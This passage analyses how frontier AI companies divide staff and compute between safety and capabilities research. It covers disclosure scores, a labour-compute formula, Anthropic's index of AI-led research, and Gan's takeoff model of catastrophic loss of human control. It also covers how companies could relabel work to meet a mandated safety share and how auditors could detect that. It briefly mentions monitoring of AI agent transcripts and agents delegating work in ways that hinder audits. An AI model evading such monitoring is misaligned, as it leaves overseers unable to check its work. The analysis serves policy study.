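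None of the indicators covers safety spending, but two come close. One covers how a company divides compute among the teams that build and release a model, and the other how it organises its staff. A company that disclosed both in detail, listing safety teams separately, would give outsiders much of what they need to calculate a safety share.

Both indicators belong to a group of 34 on the resources behind a model. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each earned at most three of the 34 points, and Mistral earned none. IBM earned all 34, including the point for compute allocation. IBM may have less to lose by disclosing such details because its models are not among the most capable, but its score shows that a company can publish them.

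Two people independently scored each company on each indicator and agreed 89.4% of the time. The Future of Life Institute publishes no comparable figure for its reviewers. Agreement is easier here because checking whether a company has published a fact takes less judgement than grading its plans. The scores still depend on how much effort companies make. After companies saw their draft scores and sent corrections and new information, the average rose by 9.71 points, nearly a quarter of the final average.

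### When companies disclose nothing

A blank in any of these tables has several possible explanations:

| Explanation | Example |
|---|---|
| The company didn't do the work | OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it had not tested GPT-5.5 by training it to excel at dangerous tasks |
| The company did the work but didn't publish it | Z.ai has at least ten safety staff and no papers on the institute's list |
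| The company published it in another form | OpenAI's tests using simulated conversations earn no tick in Stanford HAI's table |
| The company published it, but the searchers missed it | An AI agent found information that Wan and colleagues' own team had missed, on 13 indicators per company on average |

We know about OpenAI's missing test only because the company disclosed it. OpenAI's stated reason was that the test matters mainly for models that outsiders can download and retrain.

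How much a company discloses can also depend on where it is based. The Future of Life Institute told its reviewers that Chinese companies may make fewer voluntary safety commitments partly because their regulators have different expectations. Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence when grading governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral. Some found little to evaluate, while others pointed out that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers either.

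The usual reply is that outsiders can't give credit for work they can't see. If graders assumed that silent companies were doing good work, those companies would have little reason to publish anything, and the public would have to trust them. The institute's reviewers argued that companies' safety claims now need external verification. These are good reasons to withhold credit for undisclosed work. But the institute can't check individual claims about disclosed work and has to assume that official reports are true, so a company can get credit for work it has overstated.

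Silence is also some evidence that a company does little safety work, because companies usually benefit from publicising good work. This evidence is stronger when more of the companies doing safety work publish it. Suppose that 50 of 100 companies do substantial safety work and 60% of those 50 publish it. Of the 70 silent companies, 20 (about 29%) then do substantial work. If only 10% published, the share would be 45 of 95 (about 47%), only slightly below the 50% for all companies.

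xAI's silence on safety benchmarks is therefore weak evidence about its safety work, since it was equally silent on capability benchmarks. A company that publishes most of its research but nothing on safety gives more cause for suspicion. A grader can fairly give Z.ai no credit for papers it hasn't published, but a volunteer who recorded its safety staff as zero would be wrong by at least ten people, if work on preventing jailbreaks counts.

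## From the figures to a judgement of balance

People who quote a low safety share often want to show that safety research gets too little money. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Safety makes up a small share of AI research.
2. The published share reflects the real effort that goes into safety.
3. Effort buys safety at about the same rate as it buys capabilities.
4. Keeping AI safe requires a larger share than safety has now.
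5. So safety research is underfunded.

A reader who is 80% sure of each of the four premises, and whose doubts about them are unrelated, should be only 41% sure that all four are true. The conclusion could still be right for other reasons.

### Share and amount

Someone who doubts that safety's share of AI research is small can point to how safety research is defined. Published figures for its share of papers range from about 2% to about 16%, and Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute excludes work that serves both safety and capabilities. Counting all of that work as safety could make the compute share several times larger.

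Safety is a minority on every published count. Even if safety papers make up 16% of the total, researchers produce more than five other papers for each one. A company would probably have to count a lot of ordinary product training as safety research for safety to reach half of its research compute. The first premise therefore holds if "small" just means a minority, but using the word to mean "smaller than it should be" assumes the conclusion.

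Safety's share can also fall while the amount of safety research grows. If AI safety were a fixed list of problems, only the amount would matter. If each new capability brings new problems, safety research may have to grow as fast as capabilities research to keep up.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model of how an AI company should divide its chips. Gan assumes that the speed at which researchers learn about safety depends on safety's share of compute, not the amount. A company that keeps the share at 5% while its compute doubles therefore learns about safety no faster than before. A reader who rejects this assumption has much less reason to worry about a falling share.

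### Combining staff and compute

The second premise, that the share reflects real effort, is open to the objection that different inputs give different shares. Harbour AI, the invented company, devotes 15% of its research staff but only 5% of its research compute to safety. One could reply by combining the two shares.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula for how staff and chips together produce better AI software. Researchers think of ideas and write the code to test them, and compute runs the tests. More of one input helps less when the other is scarce, because untested ideas are of little use and so are chips with nothing worth running. The formula is

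software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Doubling labour alone raises progress by 46%, doubling compute alone raises it by 37%, and doubling both doubles progress.

To get a rough combined share for safety, assume that a company puts 10% of its research staff and 6% of its research compute into safety. The 6% is Anthropic's figure for one week, and the 10% is invented. Then

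0.10^0.55 × 0.06^0.45 = 0.282 × 0.282 ≈ 0.08

With 10% of the company's staff and 6% of its compute, safety research would move at about 8% of the speed it would reach with all of both. The same calculation for the remaining 90% of staff and 94% of compute gives 92%. The table shows how the result changes with other assumed shares.

| Safety's share of research staff | Safety's share of research compute | Combined share |
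|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 7.9% |
| 5% | 6% | 5.4% |
| 20% | 6% | 11.6% |
| 10% | 1% | 3.5% |
| 10% | 16% | 12.4% |

The exponents matter little when the two shares are close, because the combined share always falls between them. If safety research depended much more on people, with exponents of 0.8 and 0.2, the combined share in the first row would rise only to 9%. The staff share is the less reliable input because companies don't publish it.

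Other assumptions matter more. The formula describes progress in software, and safety research may work differently. It gives no progress without compute, which is clearly wrong for research such as proving theorems about AI systems by hand. Gan instead assumes that half of what a company normally learns about safety needs no compute of its own, because staff learn it in ways such as studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of safety's share of compute. Under these assumptions, doubling the share from 5% to 10% speeds up learning by about 20%, compared with 37% under the formula that Tadepalli uses.

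The formula also treats all research labour as equally good, and using a headcount in it is risky. Tadepalli credits the formula to Ryan Greenblatt and links to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which measures labour by speed. There, a fourfold gain means that AI helps as much as if every employee worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Adding people is less useful than speeding them up, because people have to coordinate and some duplicate each other's work. A team with a tenth of the staff therefore probably supplies more than a tenth of the useful labour. If doubling the number of people gives only 1.5 times as much useful labour, safety's combined share rises from 8% to about 13%.

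The combined figure is better than a staff or compute share alone for comparing two companies, or one company in two different years, if the formula is the same each time. It measures effort, though, so an 8% share doesn't mean that safety research removes 8% of the danger.

### Research done by AI

A headcount leaves out AI agents, which now do a large part of the labour at frontier companies. The best published evidence is Anthropic's index of the share of its AI research done by AI. According to IT之家, Claude led about 26% of the measured research work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude at least collaborated with people on more than 90% of the work, but did none of it entirely on its own.

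To build the index, Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model research tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, 378 of them at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff and AI carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated the degree of automation. The ratings use Epoch AI's scale, which runs from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no person involved). At AL4, AI can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise.

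A rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of the method, but the exact figures may be somewhat off. One Claude model judged how much work another had done, and both could share blind spots. Staff could check this by rating a sample of tasks themselves without seeing the model's answers. A list based on July's tasks may also describe February's work poorly. And AI can make people faster at tasks they still lead, so leading 26% of the work isn't the same as supplying 26% of the labour.

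People disagree about the size of that effect. Cotra started from METR's finding that capabilities progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Labour is only one input to that progress, so AI must have multiplied labour by much more than two, and Cotra's very uncertain estimate is about ten. Anthropic staff informally reported a factor of about twelve. The Redwood Research post, written about an earlier model, described even a factor of four as very unlikely. Tadepalli argues that METR attributes too much of the acceleration, 80%, to AI. Anthropic had good reason to give researchers more compute as AI made them faster, and after allowing for that, Tadepalli puts AI's share below half.

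The safety share depends on whether AI helps safety and capabilities researchers equally. Harbour has 6 full-time equivalents (FTE) in safety and 34 in other research. The table shows each group's share of useful labour if AI agents multiply the two groups' work by different amounts.

| AI multiplies safety labour by | AI multiplies other research labour by | Safety's share of labour |
|---|---|---|
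| 1 | 1 | 15% |
| 10 | 10 | 15% |
| 3 | 10 | 5% |
| 10 | 3 | 37% |

Harbour's headcount is the same in every row, so a volunteer who counted its staff would report 15% each time. A company might automate capabilities research faster than safety research because benchmark scores quickly show whether an agent has succeeded, while success in safety is often harder to measure.

Agents run on chips, so as they do more of the research, safety's share of compute becomes a better measure of its share of labour too. If agents did all the research, and safety got 6% of the compute for running them and 6% of the compute for experiments, safety's combined share would be 6% however many people the company employed.

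### What a unit of effort buys

Even a perfect measure of effort would not settle the third premise, because a chip-hour or a month of work may do more for safety than for capabilities. Anthropic made a similar point about its own 6%, noting that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. Researchers can look for a dangerous behaviour in a finished model with a tiny fraction of the chips that trained it. If safety projects typically use a tenth as much compute as capabilities projects, a company that gives safety 6% of its compute could run 60 safety projects for every 94 capabilities projects.

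A company whose safety projects each need few resources may still run too few of them. It could use the resources it saves to run more, and whether it should depends on how many useful projects still lack chips or staff. Under Gan's square-root assumption, each additional chip would be less useful than the last, but still useful.

A second objection is that one safety result can benefit every company. Frontier companies tend to keep their best capabilities results secret, so several of them may pay to discover the same thing. They have less reason to hide a method for making models refuse dangerous requests. Suppose five equal companies each do 6 units of safety research and 94 of other research. If they share all their safety results and never duplicate one another's work, each company benefits from 30 units of safety research alongside its own 94 units of other research, so safety makes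 up 24% of the total.

This example favours the objection, because companies also learn from each other's capabilities research through published papers, new hires and products they can study. If capabilities results spread as freely as safety results, the share falls back to 6%. Engineers may also have to adapt a safety method to each model, and the method doesn't help at a company that decides not to use it. Sharing surely makes safety research more useful, but nobody has measured by how much.

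Safety research could also be less productive than capabilities research. Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they tested were closely correlated with models' general ability, which makes it harder for researchers to know whether a method has made a model safer. Low productivity would both strengthen and weaken the case for more funding, because safety would need more effort to reach a given standard but each additional dollar would achieve less.

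A shortage of researchers or chips can also limit safety research. Under the formula Tadepalli uses, a company that doubles its safety compute without adding researchers gets 37% more progress, and one that doubles its safety staff without adding compute gets 46% more. Donors who want the full benefit have to increase both, and if good researchers are scarce, part of the new money may only raise their pay.

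### How much is enough

The fourth premise is about what safety requires, which none of the counts measures. A current share of 6% could be enough if the remaining problems are easy or the danger is small, but it could also be far too low. Some people think that no share would be enough while companies keep building more capable systems. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI over safety concerns and now runs the AI Futures Project, doesn't believe companies can safely scale up AI. He wants the leading companies to avoid using their computing power to improve models.

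Gan's model at least shows what an answer would have to include. It covers an 18-month "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate coding and ends when AI outperforms the top human experts. At the start, capabilities research has 50% of all compute, safety research has 5% and customers have 45%. A regulator may take compute from customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the value of the services they would have received during the period. At a constant rate, this limit allows safety research to have 14.8% of all compute.

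Using more of that safety compute early works better, because knowledge gained early reduces every later risk. With this timing, the probability of a catastrophic loss of human control falls from 75% to 51%. If the initial probability is 25%, it falls to 14%.

These results depend heavily on the judgements in the model. The 75% comes from an example by the AI Futures Project. Gan set the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the 75% to 40%, a figure also based on that group's judgement. A reader who expects safety researchers to learn less in a year would calculate a smaller benefit from the extra compute. Gan also assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date and that the danger ends when the takeoff period does. Gan presents the numbers as the consequences of one scenario, not as estimates.

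The model still helps show why people who accept the same 6% can disagree about whether it is enough. In both of Gan's cases, the extra safety compute removes roughly half of the underlying hazard. If the same held for someone who puts the risk at 1%, the extra compute would lower it by about half a percentage point, compared with 24 points for someone who starts at 75%. The customers would give up the same services in each case. Most people would want to avoid even a small chance of such a catastrophe, but a large transfer is much easier to justify at 75%.

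One can also argue for more funding without using the shares. Mills describes the commercial pressure on companies that plan to go public at enormous valuations. According to Goldman Sachs, the industry will spend more than $7 trillion on scaling AI over the next five years, and the companies will have to outpace competitors to profit from it. They gain most of the benefit from a faster release, but other people would suffer much of the harm from an accident. Economists generally expect companies to spend too little on preventing harm to others.

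Mills also reports a reply that companies could face civil or criminal liability if they fail to make their products safe. Liability works best for harms that a court can trace to one product and that the company can afford to pay for. It would do much less to prevent a disaster large enough to bankrupt the company. The argument from incentives is therefore stronger for severe risks than for everyday faults, though it can't show whether the right share is 10% or 40%.

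### Proposals for a minimum share

According to Gan, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and co-authors called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. This target is not directly comparable with Anthropic's 6% of research compute, because it is a share of spending and because "ethical use" could include work that a narrow definition of AI safety leaves out.

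A company can meet a target for a share in several ways. Harbour spends $3 million of its $40 million research budget on safety, or 7.5%. It could reach a third by any of these changes:

| Change at Harbour | Safety spending | Other research spending | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | $37 million | $40 million |
| Move money to safety | $13.3 million | $26.7 million | $40 million |
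| Add money for safety | $18.5 million | $37 million | $55.5 million |
| Cut other research | $3 million | $6 million | $9 million |

The last change meets the target without any new spending on safety research. That might satisfy someone who mainly wants to slow capabilities research, but it would not satisfy someone who wants more safety research. A minimum amount, or a minimum share combined with a rule against cutting safety spending, would exclude that change.

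According to Gan, the AI Futures Project has proposed one minimum share of compute for serving customers and another for transparent safety research, along with limits on which model a company may use for research and a monthly ceiling on risk. The two minimums would also limit the share left for capabilities research. If, hypothetically, the rules reserved 50% for customers and 20% for safety, capabilities research could have at most 30%. The transparency requirement could help outsiders see whether the safety research is real.

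Gan mainly asks where extra safety compute should come from. Taking it from customers reduces their service now but keeps capabilities on schedule. Taking it from capabilities research delays every later model. The delay gives safety researchers more time to learn before each advance, but it also exposes people to existing systems for longer and postpones when the company finishes its capabilities research and can use those chips for customers.

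Whether it is better to take compute from customers or from research depends on how useful the chips would be to customers on that day. If customers could use all of them, taking compute from customers during the takeoff period removes 0.084 units of hazard for each unit of service they lose, compared with 0.062 when the compute comes from research. If customers could use none of them, finishing early is worth much less, and taking compute from research removes 0.111 units. The two sources are equally good when customers would end up with 63.5% of all compute.

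The answer also depends on how a company initially divides its compute. Taking a given amount from a large research programme causes a shorter delay than taking it from a small one. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers. On that basis, the company would lose less by taking compute from capabilities research, even if customers could use every chip this frees. In the model, halving the research share postpones the end of the 18-month period by only about four months, because the company's stock of chips keeps growing.

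For these calculations, Gan assumes that a regulator can see how a company uses its compute and can enforce the rules, and that the company has no aims of its own. A real company required to use a set share of its compute for safety would have a strong reason to change what it calls safety.

### Relabelling under a target

Suppose a law requires Harbour to use 20% of its research compute for safety. Harbour uses 10 million chip-hours a year for research, of which 500,000, or 5%, go to safety. It could comply without starting a new safety experiment. It first reclassifies as safety a human-feedback project that uses 1 million chip-hours, on the grounds that the project makes its assistant refuse dangerous requests more often. That brings the share to 15%. It then moves 2.5 million chip-hours of capabilities research to rented computers that its reports don't cover. Safety now accounts for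 1.5 million of 7.5 million reported chip-hours, or 20%.

Companies could also meet a target with genuine safety research that achieves little. A manager whose team was below its safety compute target in December could rerun an old test on a thousand times as many prompts. This would correctly count as safety research even though the result would be almost worthless.

| What the company does | Why the share rises | What an auditor could look for |
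|---|---|---|
| Relabels mixed-purpose training as safety | More work counts as safety | The same team, code and data under a new label, with the results going into a product |
| Counts its safety filters as research | More work counts as safety | Programs that process customer requests and test no new idea |
| Repeats or enlarges cheap experiments | Safety uses more chips | Nearly identical jobs whose results nobody uses |
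| Moves capabilities research out of the reports, or files it under serving customers | The total shrinks | Chip purchases and cloud bills that exceed the reported use, or training jobs filed as customer service |

A strict definition prevents some of this. If the law used Anthropic's rule and classed all mixed-purpose work as capabilities research, Harbour couldn't reclassify its human-feedback project. But work that makes a product safer while improving it wouldn't count towards the target, so managers might favour separate safety studies over changes to the product that protect more people. Gan notes that legitimate safety research can also advance capabilities, and such research might not count either.

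Auditors would find it easiest to check the totals, because chips are easier to count than researchers' hours. Gan cites earlier work showing that chip monitoring can help enforce rules on large training runs and that cloud providers can distinguish training a model from running a finished one. Auditors could use these methods to find a training run that a company had reported as customer service. They couldn't use them to tell whether the run was for safety or capabilities, a distinction Gan considers harder to make.

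For that, an auditor would need to look at individual projects. Planning documents from before the law took effect would show whether Harbour had already wanted the human-feedback project for its product. Later records would show what Harbour did with the trained model. If the model became part of the next commercial release and nobody published or used any safety findings, the new label would be hard to defend.

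Random checks could catch large-scale relabelling even if auditors missed most cases. Suppose half of the compute that a company reports as safety really goes to capabilities research, and an auditor who examines a mislabelled project recognises it only a quarter of the time. If the auditor examines 30 projects, sampled the way Dean and Larsen propose, the chance of catching at least one mislabelled project is about 98%.

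One doubtful project doesn't prove that a company cheated, because honest people often classify research differently. The people who labelled papers for ETO agreed only 75% of the time. An auditor could learn more from the direction of the disagreements. If a company and an auditor disagree about 40 projects and the company calls 35 of them safety, carelessness is unlikely to be the reason. But the auditor might be stricter than the company, so the same auditor should also classify projects from before the target took effect. If the disagreements are one-sided only after that date, that is good evidence of relabelling.

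Agents make such checks harder. According to Mills, the complexity of AI systems and the thousands of partly autonomous agents will make it extremely difficult to audit them in real time. An agent working on a safety project can also pass tasks to dozens of other agents, and if the log records only the original project, all their work would count as safety. Anthropic's monitoring of its own agents, for example, flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and people review about 50 of them. An auditor would probably also have to use AI to sort the records, and then check a sample by hand.

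Companies may also limit what an auditor can publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes an investigation with unusually good access, in which Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold details that could speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, state that Anthropic had made redactions, and say which findings depended on the redacted evidence. Even with this access, some questions remained open because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

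An auditor of a mandated share could publish more, because a percentage, the rules for sorting projects and the number of disputed cases would reveal little useful to competitors. But readers would still have to trust the auditor's judgement about the projects. Mills reports doubts about the independence of outside safety groups, because some have close ties to the industry and AI researchers share a pool of investors and funders. A regulator could choose and pay the auditors itself, but it would have to find people who can recognise capabilities research that has been labelled as safety research, and many of them work for the companies.
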